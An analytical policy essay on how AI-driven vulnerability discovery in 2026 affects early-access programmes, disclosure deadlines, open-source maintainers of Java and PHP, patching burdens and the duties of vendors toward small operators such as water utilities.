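Size alone isn't decisive, though. The security firm Trail of Bits says in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) that it reported eight problems to the maintainers of aiohttp, an open-source networking library, and that they wrote and merged all the fixes within hours. Hundreds of uncertain reports would be much harder to handle than eight carefully prepared ones, even for willing maintainers.

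Early access mainly gives vendors time. With Mythos Preview they probably didn't get much, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same AISI attack simulation within weeks. Those weeks helped vendors that could find and fix flaws quickly, but may have done very little for any that only added the flaws to a list of several thousand.

### Fewer flaws or fewer break-ins?

A patch helps only if an attacker would otherwise have used the flaw. By mid-November, only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 CVE entries created in 2026 had reached CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. The figure for Microsoft's products was 26 as of October. In August, Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that far more vulnerabilities were becoming public, but the number exploited wasn't growing from year to year.

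Garrity complains that attackers have used almost none of the flaws credited to Glasswing. Supporters of early access could answer that vendors are fixing the flaws before attackers get to them, while sceptics could say that most were never worth an attacker's time. The figures fit both explanations, and CISA's catalogue includes only the exploitation that somebody noticed.

The maintainers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, say that AI tools have several times found a security bug that a different researcher then found independently. In response, they have begun releasing fixes more often instead of waiting to collect a batch. These cases are some evidence for Ozment's view that fixing a flaw deprives attackers of one they might have found.

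To find out whether early access reduces break-ins, researchers would have to compare similar products from vendors with and without it, and count the flaws that attackers exploited before a patch existed. Anthropic chose its first partners because their software was so important, so simply comparing them with other vendors would be misleading. SRLabs (2026), a security consultancy, suggests a more modest measure for open-source code, which is how often maintainers accept a report, then merge and release a fix, and how often other projects adopt that fix. Anthropic tracks only the early steps of this process.

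### OpenAI's wider programme

About three weeks after Glasswing began, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) criticised the idea of a small circle of partners. It argued that attackers would not wait and that developers should equip trusted defenders "at every level". OpenAI's programme for this, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives people more capable and less restricted models in stages. Someone checking their own code needs little vetting, but an organisation that wants a model with fewer restrictions has to accept identity checks, monitoring and security commitments.

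OpenAI gives priority to organisations whose work can protect thousands or millions of others, such as cloud companies and large security vendors. It expects small hospitals and water utilities to get help through these companies, because many couldn't operate the models themselves.

In May, OpenAI launched Daybreak, which offers organisations vulnerability scans. Organisations had to apply for a scan or contact OpenAI's sales team. *Policy Pulse* lists three versions of the model behind it: GPT-5.5 with its normal safeguards, GPT-5.5 for vetted defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a less restricted version for authorised attack testing. The launch partners included the security companies Snyk, Tenable, Trail of Bits and Zscaler.

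Glasswing and Trusted Access are more alike than OpenAI's criticism suggests. Anthropic began with a few organisations and then added more, while OpenAI began with a broad principle but keeps its most permissive model for a small group. Anthropic also now lets verified security professionals use its public models with some safeguards removed. In September, Google also limited its Gemini Cyber model to vetted defenders, according to *Policy Pulse*.

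Vendors need outside researchers to find flaws in their products, and wider access helps those researchers. One of them found the OpenSSH flaw that attackers were exploiting in November, and the research firm Calif found a serious one in Java. But each new account is one that an attacker might steal or obtain by lying. No published figures show how often this has happened under either programme, so it is hard to say how wide access should be.

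### Who should choose the defenders?

At present the developer mostly decides who gets early access. It knows the model best and can withdraw access if someone abuses it, but it is also choosing among customers and competitors. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview from the first day, while many of their smaller rivals did not. Anthropic also gave access to Google and Microsoft, which compete with it in AI, so it wasn't helping only its friends. Still, a head start in finding flaws is worth money to a security company, and the companies left out have no obvious way to appeal.

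Researchers outside the United States and Europe reported in August 2026 that they had lost access to OpenAI's programme. OpenAI had said in April that it would expand the programme over time with "trusted democratic allies and partners". Limiting access by country may keep a model from some hostile governments, but a person's country is little evidence of whether they are trustworthy. Maintainers live all over the world, and a flaw in shared code affects American hospitals wherever its maintainer lives.

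In June the US government itself chose the defenders through the export-control directive that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Security executives and researchers objected in the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026). Signatories included Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor, Abhishek Arya of Google, and Anthony Bettini, whose company VulnCheck employs Garrity.

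Like Anthropic, they said that other models could do what had alarmed the government, naming GPT-5.5, other Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7. They added that any model must recognise insecure code to write secure code, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. They therefore argued that the directive had taken good tools from defenders, while attackers could still use other models for the same purposes.

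These claims partly conflict. If other models are nearly as good, defenders who lost access to Fable and Mythos could have switched to one of them with little loss. The signatories can reply that the models were equal on the task that worried the government, but Anthropic's were better for defence overall. That is plausible, but they don't measure the difference. Their argument also weakens the case for Glasswing, whose value depends on the early model being better than what everyone else can use.

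Not all the signatories wanted AI regulation, but they asked that any rules be based on scientific tests, made democratically, enforced transparently with time to fix problems, and no more restrictive than safety requires. These would also be sensible conditions for how a developer decides who gets early access to a model. A company could publish its criteria, give reasons when it refuses an applicant, and let someone independent hear appeals. It wouldn't have to name every participant, since a full list might show thieves where to look for the model.

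If access has to be limited, the vendors and maintainers of widely used code have the best claim to early access, because one fix from them protects everyone who installs it. OpenAI's priorities largely follow this reasoning. The reasoning is weaker for security products, because early access also gives one company an advantage over its competitors. A model developer should probably give competing security firms access at the same time and on the same terms.

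### What early access obliges a vendor to do

A vendor that scans its product with a powerful model learns about flaws it could previously claim not to know about. It then has a duty to fix the serious ones, or at least to tell customers how to protect themselves until it can. Early access also gives the vendor a model that the developer withholds from the public for the public's benefit, so it seems fair to ask for some evidence that the public benefited.

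Anthropic planned to report publicly within 90 days on the vulnerabilities fixed, according to New Kerala's *Anthropic announces 'Project Glasswing' in alliance with tech giants* (2026). Its May update came well within that time, but it gave only a total and a few examples for partners. The dashboard doesn't provide the missing details because it covers only open-source findings.

Anthropic's deadlines have a similar gap because they apply only to flaws that Anthropic finds. For flaws reported from January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces the usual 90 days with 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days. A volunteer may therefore have a month to fix a flaw before Anthropic publishes it, but the policy sets no deadline for Microsoft, one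 of the world's richest companies, to fix a flaw it finds in Windows using Anthropic's model.

Deadlines seem to make vendors act faster. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reported that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. The team had granted exceptions to its deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases. This is Google's account of its own policy, and other changes in those years may have contributed, but the effect is what one would expect.

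In 2025 the team began testing a way to be open without helping attackers much. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the names of the vendor and product and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). Glasswing partners could reveal even less by publishing only how many flaws they had confirmed and fixed, how long the fixes took, and how many serious flaws were still open after 90 days.

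Vendors might object that this would punish those who search hardest for flaws. With raw counts, a company that found and fixed 2,000 flaws could look worse in the news than one that never searched, and some vendors might decline to join. Reporting the share of serious flaws fixed on time would reduce that risk, and Anthropic could make such reporting a condition of access so that no partner had to go first.

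Secrecy is also becoming a less reliable way to give vendors time to fix flaws. Details of two serious flaws that Calif had found leaked before their planned announcements, one in the programming language PHP in October and one in Java in November. Hackaday reports that Oracle and the open-source OpenJDK project released fixes the same afternoon as the Java leak. The fixes were probably nearly ready. A leak would be much worse for a vendor with hundreds of confirmed flaws and no patches.

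## Who repairs shared open-source code when AI finds the flaws?

Shared open-source code is the hardest case for assigning a duty to repair flaws. Most commercial software contains open-source code that its vendor didn't write and that the maintainers give away under licences disclaiming any warranty. A company that writes its whole product earns money from it and can also fix its flaws. With shared code, the person best able to fix a flaw may never have sold anything, while the companies that profit may employ nobody who understands the code.

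In 2026 the security firm Calif used AI to find serious flaws in Java and PHP, two programming languages that much of the world's software depends on. Large companies maintain Java, while a small foundation maintains PHP.

### Java: one flaw, many repairs

Java programs run on software called a runtime. Most Java runtimes come from OpenJDK, an open-source project that Oracle maintains with independent developers and companies including Red Hat, Amazon and Microsoft, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps*. Calif says about 90% of Fortune 500 companies use Java.

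Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938), a flaw in OpenJDK, could let an attacker take over some servers without a password. Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug*, reports that Quang Luong of the security startup Calif found it in about an hour and built the first working exploit in two more, for less than $200 in AI costs. That price doesn't include his expertise. According to Mediasat's *Security startup Calif finds critical Java flaw, Oracle patches it* (2026), Luong told OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which parts of OpenJDK to examine, and most of Codex's early findings were useless.

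Security firms disagreed about the danger. The flaw affects only certain Intel and AMD processors, and VulnCheck doesn't expect widespread exploitation, according to Help Net Security's *Java4Shell OpenJDK flaw* (2026). But Gal Elbaz of Oligo Security called the technical barriers "clearly surmountable" (Otto, *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention*, 2026). Nobody had reported an attack by 18 November.

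Calif's duty was to report the flaw to people who could fix it and to keep the details from everyone else. Oracle credited Luong and a colleague with the discovery, and Mediasat cites a *New York Times* report that Calif also warned Google, Microsoft and the Five Eyes intelligence agencies before going public. After some details leaked, Calif published its findings on 17 November. It held back its exploits for particular products to give users time to update.

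Oracle and the OpenJDK project released fixes the same day. Several companies, including Amazon, Red Hat, Microsoft and SAP, make their own versions of Java from OpenJDK, so each had to add the fix and release it to its users. With an ordinary commercial product, only the customers would have had work left to do. Amazon had already released its fix while Red Hat was still working on its versions, according to Financial Express.

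Many vendors also include a copy of Java in their other products. Tom's Hardware's *Critical Java vulnerability puts millions of sites, services, and devices at risk* names IBM, Siemens and Broadcom among the companies that had to issue their own updates. A hospital that bought such a product may not know it contains Java. CISA told organisations to look for these copies because they may not appear separately in a list of installed software. If the hospital finds one, Hacktron's *Java4Shell* advises following the vendor's update procedure instead of replacing the copy of Java directly.

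These vendors have the clearest duty of anyone in the chain after Oracle. OpenJDK's developers can't update devices they don't know about, and customers can't safely do it alone. The vendor chose the component, sold the product and controls the updates, even though it didn't write the flaw.

Some vendors will probably fail to act. Hacktron notes that several affected versions of Java no longer receive updates. A vendor that used one of them has to move its product to a newer version, which takes more work than installing a patch. Calif's chief executive, Thai Duong, expects unpatched systems to remain at risk for five to ten years.

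### PHP: a foundation with one full-time employee

PHP may run up to 70% of websites. The non-profit PHP Foundation, which supports the language, has one full-time employee, 14 mostly part-time contractors and an unpaid board, according to The Straits Times' *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says*. In October 2026 PHP's developers fixed two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

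The Foundation had seen signs of one of them two years earlier. In 2024 outside experts audited PHP's core code in a review commissioned by Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency (The PHP Foundation, *PHP Core Security Audit Results*, 2025). While fixing what they had found, a developer contracted by the Foundation noticed another memory problem. Nobody knew how an attacker could use it, so more obvious flaws took priority.

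The possible fixes could also break existing programs or make it easier to crash a server, and one would have forced other people to change their add-ons. The security team couldn't agree on a fix, and the work stalled, according to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない* (2026).

On 11 August 2026, twelve days into its own audit, Calif reported that an attacker could use the problem to run code. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. The developers then made the repair their top priority. While they worked, OpenAI and the security company Wiz reported further ways to attack, the last on 18 September.

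Cyprus Mail's *Websites down worldwide as critical cyber-security update issued* (2026) quotes the Foundation as calling the delay since 2024 "a structural failure". That is fair, but the Foundation is less to blame than a company that ignores a known flaw, because in 2024 it only suspected a problem and every possible fix had drawbacks. Once it knew that attackers could use the flaw, it acted. It also plans to let developers settle such questions by majority vote and to involve its leaders earlier.

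The release went badly. The developers had given the fix in advance to companies that distribute PHP, under an embargo, an agreement to keep it secret until everyone could publish together. On 20 October the flaws' catalogue numbers began to spread online. A self-employed consultant who had posted them later apologised and said a contact had denied there was any embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. The developers brought the release forward a day, to 21 October. Then Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working.

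The next morning Chainguard, a company that supplies maintained versions of open-source software, released the fix more than six hours before the new time. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reports the Foundation's complaint that attackers could now study the fix while most users still couldn't install it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that he had consulted several researchers and had released the fix to everyone, not only to his customers. Waiting also had risks, since so much was already public, but the Foundation has the better argument because a vendor's duty to its own customers doesn't entitle it to put everyone else's at risk. Most websites don't use Chainguard's versions, and the company had received the fix in confidence.

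Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to consider taking systems offline if they couldn't fix them immediately, and some government websites went offline. On 19 November, more than half of the 50 million exposed servers still lacked the patch, according to figures from the internet-scanning company Censys in Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026).

Many of these servers were probably running versions of PHP that its developers no longer supported. According to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security*, nearly 73% of PHP installations were running unsupported versions. The security team still wrote minimal fixes for three unsupported versions, according to the project's *News Archive* (2026). That seems more than it owed, since website owners had had years to upgrade.

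Attackers made millions of attempts, but about three weeks after the patch there were only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. The break-ins mainly involved Palo Alto Networks firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. But Cybernews reports dozens of compromised firewalls, and says suspected Chinese hackers also broke into a network affiliated with the US government.

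The author of a flaw isn't always the party that should be held responsible for it, as the firewalls show. Palo Alto Networks sells them to protect other people's networks and had been among the first companies with access to Claude Mythos Preview, so it was much better placed than PHP's part-time contractors to protect its customers. The customers could also have blocked outsiders from the administration pages.

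### Too many reports

Maintainers complain more about the work that comes with the flaws than about the flaws themselves. Between July and late October, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and also dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Elizabeth Barron, the PHP Foundation's director and only full-time employee, said the project was also receiving nearly twice as many proposed code changes as a year earlier, without a matching increase in reviewers.

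Anthropic said in May that maintainers faced a "deluge of low-quality, AI-generated bug reports". Its own reports added to their workload, which is why some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. This is probably too low, because the average can include only flaws that had already been patched, and in May those were a small minority.

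A false report can take as long to check as a real one, and someone who knows the code has to check it. The sender may have spent only a few minutes and a few dollars, but the maintainer bears the burden, much as vendors say they do with AI-enabled attacks.

The same complaint led to a public quarrel in late 2025 between Google and the volunteers behind FFmpeg, a free program that much other software uses to process video and audio. Google's AI tool Big Sleep had reported a flaw in FFmpeg's support for a video format from a 1990s computer game. The volunteers fixed it but told Google it should send patches or money along with its reports.

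They had a strong case against Google in particular, because it uses FFmpeg in its business and can afford to help maintain it. Their complaint that hardly anyone uses the format is weaker, because an attacker can choose which kind of file to send. A flaw in the code that handles an obscure format is dangerous wherever the program still accepts that format.

### Would silence be safer?

Finders reply that a flaw exists whether or not anyone reports it, and attackers may find it too. The PHP case is unusually strong evidence for this, because Calif and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem on the same day. A hostile team might have found it soon after.

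Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* says that Amazon's cloud business recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP flaws on 17 October, three days before the catalogue numbers spread, in one of the decoy systems it runs to attract attackers. This hints that an attacker already knew about the flaws, though the attacker might have heard about them through a leak instead of finding them. Barron said on 23 October that the Foundation had no evidence of successful attacks before disclosure. Both accounts can be true, since Amazon is only reported to have recorded an attempt.

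A clearer example comes from PaperCut, a commercial program for managing printers. A suspected attacker used hundreds of AI agents to combine two zero-days in it, starting from nothing and gaining control of a server in under four hours. The agents eventually reached at least 395 organisations, according to Azul's *53 OpenJDK Vulnerabilities Disclosed Today Set an All-Time High* (2026), which cites the security firm GreyNoise. (Azul sells Java updates and has reason to stress the danger.)

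Finders shouldn't keep serious flaws to themselves, but that doesn't justify sending everything at once. A finder with 300 suspected flaws can check them, send the worst first and agree on a pace with the maintainers. A hundred minor or mistaken reports could easily delay the repair of a flaw that attackers would use.

It also doesn't settle how long maintainers should get to fix a flaw. PHP's developers released their fix 71 days after Calif's report, although it was their top priority and some worked on it full time, through weekends. If Anthropic's 2027 deadline for serious flaws had applied to PHP, the details would have come out almost a month before the fix, even with the extension for maintainers who are making progress. PHP was an unusually difficult case, because new attack routes kept turning up until 18 September, but a premature announcement does the most harm when the flaw is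 difficult and the code is widely used.

### Patches from the finder

One remedy is to ask whoever reports a flaw to also supply a tested patch. AI has made patches easier to write, and a company with the budget to scan a thousand projects can also pay to repair some of the flaws it finds.

Writing the patch may be the easy part. PHP's developers had several possible fixes and couldn't agree on which would do the least damage, so a patch from an outsider would have given them another option to consider. A maintainer has to maintain the change for years after the finder has moved on, so someone who knows the project still has to review it.

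It may be more useful to send maintainers a reliable demonstration of the problem. Volker Dusch, who works on security for the PHP Foundation, gives maintainers of PHP projects test cases that reproduce a suspected flaw, then lets them decide whether it matters and publish on their own schedule. He had only one bad experience with a maintainer in the first month, according to The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026). This is his own account, and some of the maintainers had approached him, so those who never asked for help might be less friendly.

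A finder's responsibility for repairs should also depend on whether it profits from the code. Google can reasonably do more for FFmpeg than a student who notices a flaw. If asked for a finished patch, the student would probably not report the flaw.

### Money from the companies that use it

Another remedy is for companies that rely on shared code to fund its upkeep, but each has a reason to leave this to the others. Suppose 500 vendors use the same library, and a repair would cost $100,000 and save each of them $2,000 in expected losses.

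500 × $2,000 = $1 million

If a repair costs $100,000 and saves each of 500 vendors $2,000, it is worth ten times its cost, but no vendor would pay for it alone. Learned Hand's test, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the expected harm it prevents, would excuse all 500 if applied to each separately. If they shared the cost, each would pay $200. A common fund therefore makes sense, as does requiring every vendor to contribute, since one that pays nothing still gets the repair.

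The existing funds are small. Anthropic gave $2.5 million for maintainers to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and its Alpha-Omega project, and offered up to 40 times as much in model credits. If a good security engineer costs $200,000 a year, the $2.5 million would pay for about 12 engineers for one year. Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 projects, so each engineer would have about 80 to look after. GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, which began in late 2024 with $1.25 million, gives each project $10,000 and security training. At the same rate, $10,000 pays for about two and a half weeks of an engineer's work.

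Small sums can still help. Dusch's job exists because an Alpha-Omega grant pays for six months of full-time work, according to daily.dev. The PHP Foundation says that without its funding, several people could not have worked full time on the October repair. But the Foundation already had some money in 2024, and the repair stalled partly because nobody could decide between the options. A grant also can't quickly produce an experienced maintainer, so steady funding over years would help more than a large gift after each emergency.

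### Vendors that maintain what they ship

The remaining option is for vendors to maintain the shared code in their own products. Java already works partly this way, because Oracle, Red Hat, Amazon and others employ people to maintain it. Some companies also sell this maintenance. Azul, for example, sells updates that contain only security fixes, which customers can install with less fear of breaking something. It says OpenJDK's October update fixed 53 vulnerabilities, compared with an average of 7.6 per quarter over two years, and also contained more than 150 changes unrelated to security.

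This arrangement puts the work on companies that have revenue, customers and a way to deliver updates. It also gives them a reason to use fewer components, because they have to answer for everything in their products. Calif points out that the faulty part of OpenJDK was a speed improvement that came with every copy of Java, though few programs needed it.

A vendor may repair only its own copy of the shared code, which leaves other users exposed to attackers who can learn about the flaw by studying the vendor's update. The vendor should therefore send its fix to the project privately before releasing it, and agree with the project on a release date. Anthropic has promised to scan any open-source package that it adopts in future. Vendors could make the same promise and also commit to helping repair the flaws they find.

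Of these remedies, maintenance by the vendors who use the code seems the best one to make a duty. From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will make manufacturers responsible for the components they use. Vendors can meet part of that duty by paying the original maintainers, which is often cheaper than learning the code themselves. Common funds are still necessary for projects that thousands of companies each use a little but none would maintain alone.

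Unpaid maintainers owe much less. They should give people a private way to report flaws. They can stop maintaining a project whenever they like, but they should say so, because a vendor that knows a project has no maintainer can take it over, pay someone else to maintain it or remove the code from its products.

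## Should vendors give defensive tools to those who cannot afford them?

Only the vendor can write a patch for its software, but the patch protects nobody until an operator installs it. In the earlier invented example, 10,000 operators faced $100 million a year in expected losses, and the fix averted $60 million because 60% of them installed it. If the vendor could get another 10% of operators to install the fix by spending $2 million to make installation easier, it would avert another $10 million in losses. It would be obliged to do this for the same reason it was obliged to write the fix.

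A vendor's duty to its customers therefore seems to continue after it publishes a patch. How far that duty extends depends on why patches are hard to install and who can fix that most cheaply.

### After the patch

An operator first has to know that it owns the product, so the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) recommends keeping an accurate inventory of every system and component. The operator should then test the patch on an isolated copy of the system, because a patch can also break something. Next it has to schedule a shutdown, install the patch on every affected machine, and check that the flaw is gone and everything still works. During the shutdown, a bank may have a spare system to run, while a small water plant may need someone on site to work the pumps by hand.

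Alspach (2026) notes in *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* that many companies take weeks or months to do all this. Meanwhile, attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes, for example by spotting a check that the old version lacked. Google reported in November that hackers were using language models for this kind of analysis, according to KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

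Estimates of how long operators have before attackers exploit a flaw vary widely. The security company Recorded Future says the average time fell from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). VulnCheck put the median time from a flaw's publication to its first exploitation at 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). The firms can't be measuring the same thing, but both found that the time fell by at least a third.

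### A hundred thousand flaws

VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE entries in 2026 by the afternoon of 13 November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that another tally, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. In June, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) expected about 66,000 for the year. Some of the growth comes from VulnCheck and GitHub adding old flaws to the catalogue, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

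*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July release, a record at the time, though Business Standard gives 642 for the month. Microsoft's October and November releases were both larger. Oracle's July update contained 1,449 fixes, compared with 309 a year earlier.

It is less clear how much urgent work this creates for operators. FIRST thought in June that the number of flaws needing quick action was flat, and that the extra work would fall mainly on code maintainers. But VulnCheck says attackers exploit a steady share of flaws, about 1.4%, so a doubled total would mean twice as many exploited flaws. CISA's much smaller catalogue of exploited flaws had shown no rise by the summer.

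An operator also has to work out which flaws are urgent, and official advice differs. Clubic reports that in June CISA dropped fixed repair deadlines and told organisations to start with flaws that attackers are using and machines exposed to the internet. In April, the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, had told organisations to "patch every day" and to consider installing every patch whatever its severity, because attackers can combine minor flaws (ASD, 2026). CISA's approach suits an organisation with staff to sort flaws, while a small one might do better with Australia's simpler advice, but only if updates install automatically and rarely break anything, which both depend on the vendor.

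Bank of America could afford to hire 1,000 contractors in the second quarter to help its 3,000 employees with patching, and the contractors were still there in October, according to ITPro's *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*. They worked on the bank's own software and on code from vendors. Global Security Mag's *Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch software vulnerabilities* reports that this work and a separate effort to comply with money-laundering rules together added more than $200 million to one quarter's expenses. The bank hasn't said how many flaws it fixed.

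Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, expects the work of fixing software flaws to shrink as the bank clears its backlog. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security disagrees, because software keeps changing and new flaws keep appearing. Moynihan may be right about code that no longer changes, but a bank rewrites a lot of its code.

### Did hurried patching cause the November outages?

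In mid-November several large organisations had failures within a week, and people began to suspect that the rush to patch was causing them. Microsoft's email and workplace tools went down for about a day from 11 or 12 November (reports differ). On 13 November a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from taking off across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase had delays processing transactions on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) had failures the next day.

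Senator Mark Warner said there was good reason to think the outages were unintended effects of efforts to make systems safer. Singh reports in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, suspected the NSA had applied several patches at once.

The NSA is the only case with much evidence. The agency said its network failed during scheduled routine maintenance, but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that systems had not restarted properly after staff patched them against the PHP flaws. Microsoft blamed a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. Microsoft didn't say whether the fix was for security, and a fix that had been rolling out for months doesn't seem especially hurried.

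The other explanations have even less to do with security. Apple blamed an internal update, JPMorgan a software bug that affected its hardware, and Marriott a technical issue with sign-ins. Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) names a contractor's router as the prime suspect in the FAA failure, while President Trump blamed "very old equipment". The Microsoft, FAA and JPMorgan failures happened before Java4Shell became public on 17 November, so the rush that followed can't have caused them.

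Hurried patching therefore probably caused one of these outages and may have contributed to others. Large systems fail fairly often anyway, and a cluster of failures looks more meaningful when people are already worried. To show that patching has made outages more common, someone would have to compare the number of outages with previous years and find out what each organisation changed just before its outage.

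The risk is real even if November is weak evidence for it. Australia advises organisations to reconsider how long they test patches before installing them, and less testing will sometimes cause more breakage. An organisation with a thousand extra workers can test and recover quickly, but most organisations can't.

### A water utility with no one to call

From 27 July 2026, attackers interfered with the industrial controllers that run equipment at American water utilities. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) describes how the attackers reached controllers made by Rockwell Automation over the internet, then changed the devices' network addresses and passwords. Operators could no longer monitor or control the equipment. Some utilities lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater into the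 pipes, and there was flooding. CISA (2026) said the attacks led to boil-water notices.

By early August, attackers had targeted water utilities in at least a dozen states, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. CISA later said attackers had hit more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in July, according to SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*.

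There is little public evidence that AI played any part in these attacks. The FBI and EPA alert doesn't mention it. The NSA and other agencies warned on 19 August about exploitation scripts written with AI, but those scripts targeted Siemens controllers. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) says that AI greatly reduces the skill and time needed to write them. The activity against Siemens controllers was mostly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destruction, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*. Axios may be referring to this warning when it mentions an AI-generated script in an attack on water systems.

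It is also unclear who attacked in July. US officials suspected Iran, but investigators were considering whether the attackers had disguised their identity (Turan, 2026, *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota*).

The agencies' main advice was to take controllers off the public internet, set strong passwords and limit which computers can connect. None of this requires an AI scanner, but someone has to know that the controller is online, and that may be difficult to find out. CISA warned that operators, vendors or installers may have connected controllers through mobile modems that nobody recorded. The FBI and EPA added that a supplier may set up many utilities in the same way, so a method that works against one could work against the rest. Suppliers could help at very little cost by checking their installation records and calling their customers.

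The United States has about 152,000 public water systems. Suppose an engineer spent one day at each, worked 200 days a year and cost $200,000 a year:

152,000 ÷ 200 = 760 engineers for a year

760 × $200,000 = $152 million

Travel, new equipment and repeat visits would add to this estimate, though many of the systems are tiny and may have nothing online. The estimate is still less than Bank of America's added expenses for patching and money-laundering compliance in a single quarter.

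### What a vendor can supply

Safe defaults are probably the cheapest protection. According to the FBI and EPA, the attackers turned on password protection on some controllers, so the utilities had presumably left it off. Manufacturers could make controllers refuse remote connections until someone sets a password. This would cost little on new models but wouldn't help utilities that still use old ones.

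Automatic updates spare small operators a lot of work, especially on office computers. A vendor can send each update to a small group first and let customers return to the previous version if something breaks. These safeguards have limits. After CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024, many affected computers couldn't start properly and staff had to repair them by hand.

Automatic updates may be a bad idea for industrial controllers. The FBI and EPA tell utilities to keep a switch on the controller set to block changes, including changes to its built-in software, except during an update. That setting keeps out attackers, but it would also block the manufacturer's automatic updates, so someone has to be responsible for each update.

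Cloud services avoid the problem because the provider does the patching, and Australia's agency recommends them partly for this reason. They suit a utility's email better than its pump controls. One mistake by a provider can also affect many customers at once. Users in more than 90 countries and territories reported problems during Microsoft's November outage.

Support for old products matters most where equipment lasts a long time. Supermarkets run their refrigeration with Copeland-brand XWEB EVO controllers, for which Copeland stopped issuing fixes in March, Clubic reports. VulnCheck has published 14 flaws in the controller, including one that gives an attacker complete control without a password. An hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in a US government database, one of VulnCheck's decoy systems recorded the first attempt to exploit them. French investigators had found XWEB controllers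 among the equipment compromised in a sabotage attack on refrigerators at about 700 supermarkets. France attributes that attack to a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. VulnCheck says the attempts on its decoys were unrelated to it.

A manufacturer can't support every product forever, but it can tell buyers at the time of sale when support will end, and choose a date that reflects how long people normally keep the equipment. PHP's small team wrote fixes for three versions it no longer supported, which makes it harder for a commercial manufacturer to justify refusing to do the same when attackers are exploiting a serious flaw.

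If no patch exists, or the operator can't install it, the vendor can still recommend interim protections, such as a firewall rule that blocks dangerous requests or a list that limits which computers can connect. The vendor knows what its product's normal traffic looks like, so it can write these rules more easily than a customer can. They protect only against the routes of attack the vendor has thought of, so the operator should still replace the device eventually.

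Small operators probably need hands-on help most, but accepting it means trusting outsiders with sensitive information. In August attackers leaked nearly 850,000 files from Micro-Comm, a supplier to water utilities. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs told SC Media that the files included system designs and details of particular customers' installations. His colleague Jacob Krell made a similar point about Bank of America, which let 1,000 contractors see where its defences were weak. Vendors that offer hands-on help therefore have to protect the information they receive.

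### Charging for the evidence

Logs record what people and programs do on a system, and an operator without them may never learn of a break-in. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a Microsoft signing key to read email at about two dozen organisations, including the US State Department. The department noticed because it paid for a premium service that recorded when someone opened a message. Customers on cheaper plans didn't get those records.

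After public criticism and talks with CISA, Microsoft announced in July 2023 that it would give standard customers more of these logs at no extra charge and keep them for 180 days instead of 90. This was the right decision, because Microsoft had lost control of its own key and was charging customers extra for the records that would show the consequences.

Free logs have limited value to a utility with no security staff, because nobody will read them. An automatic alert is better, and an alert with someone to phone is better still. But each improvement costs more to provide, and the phone line requires staff at all hours.

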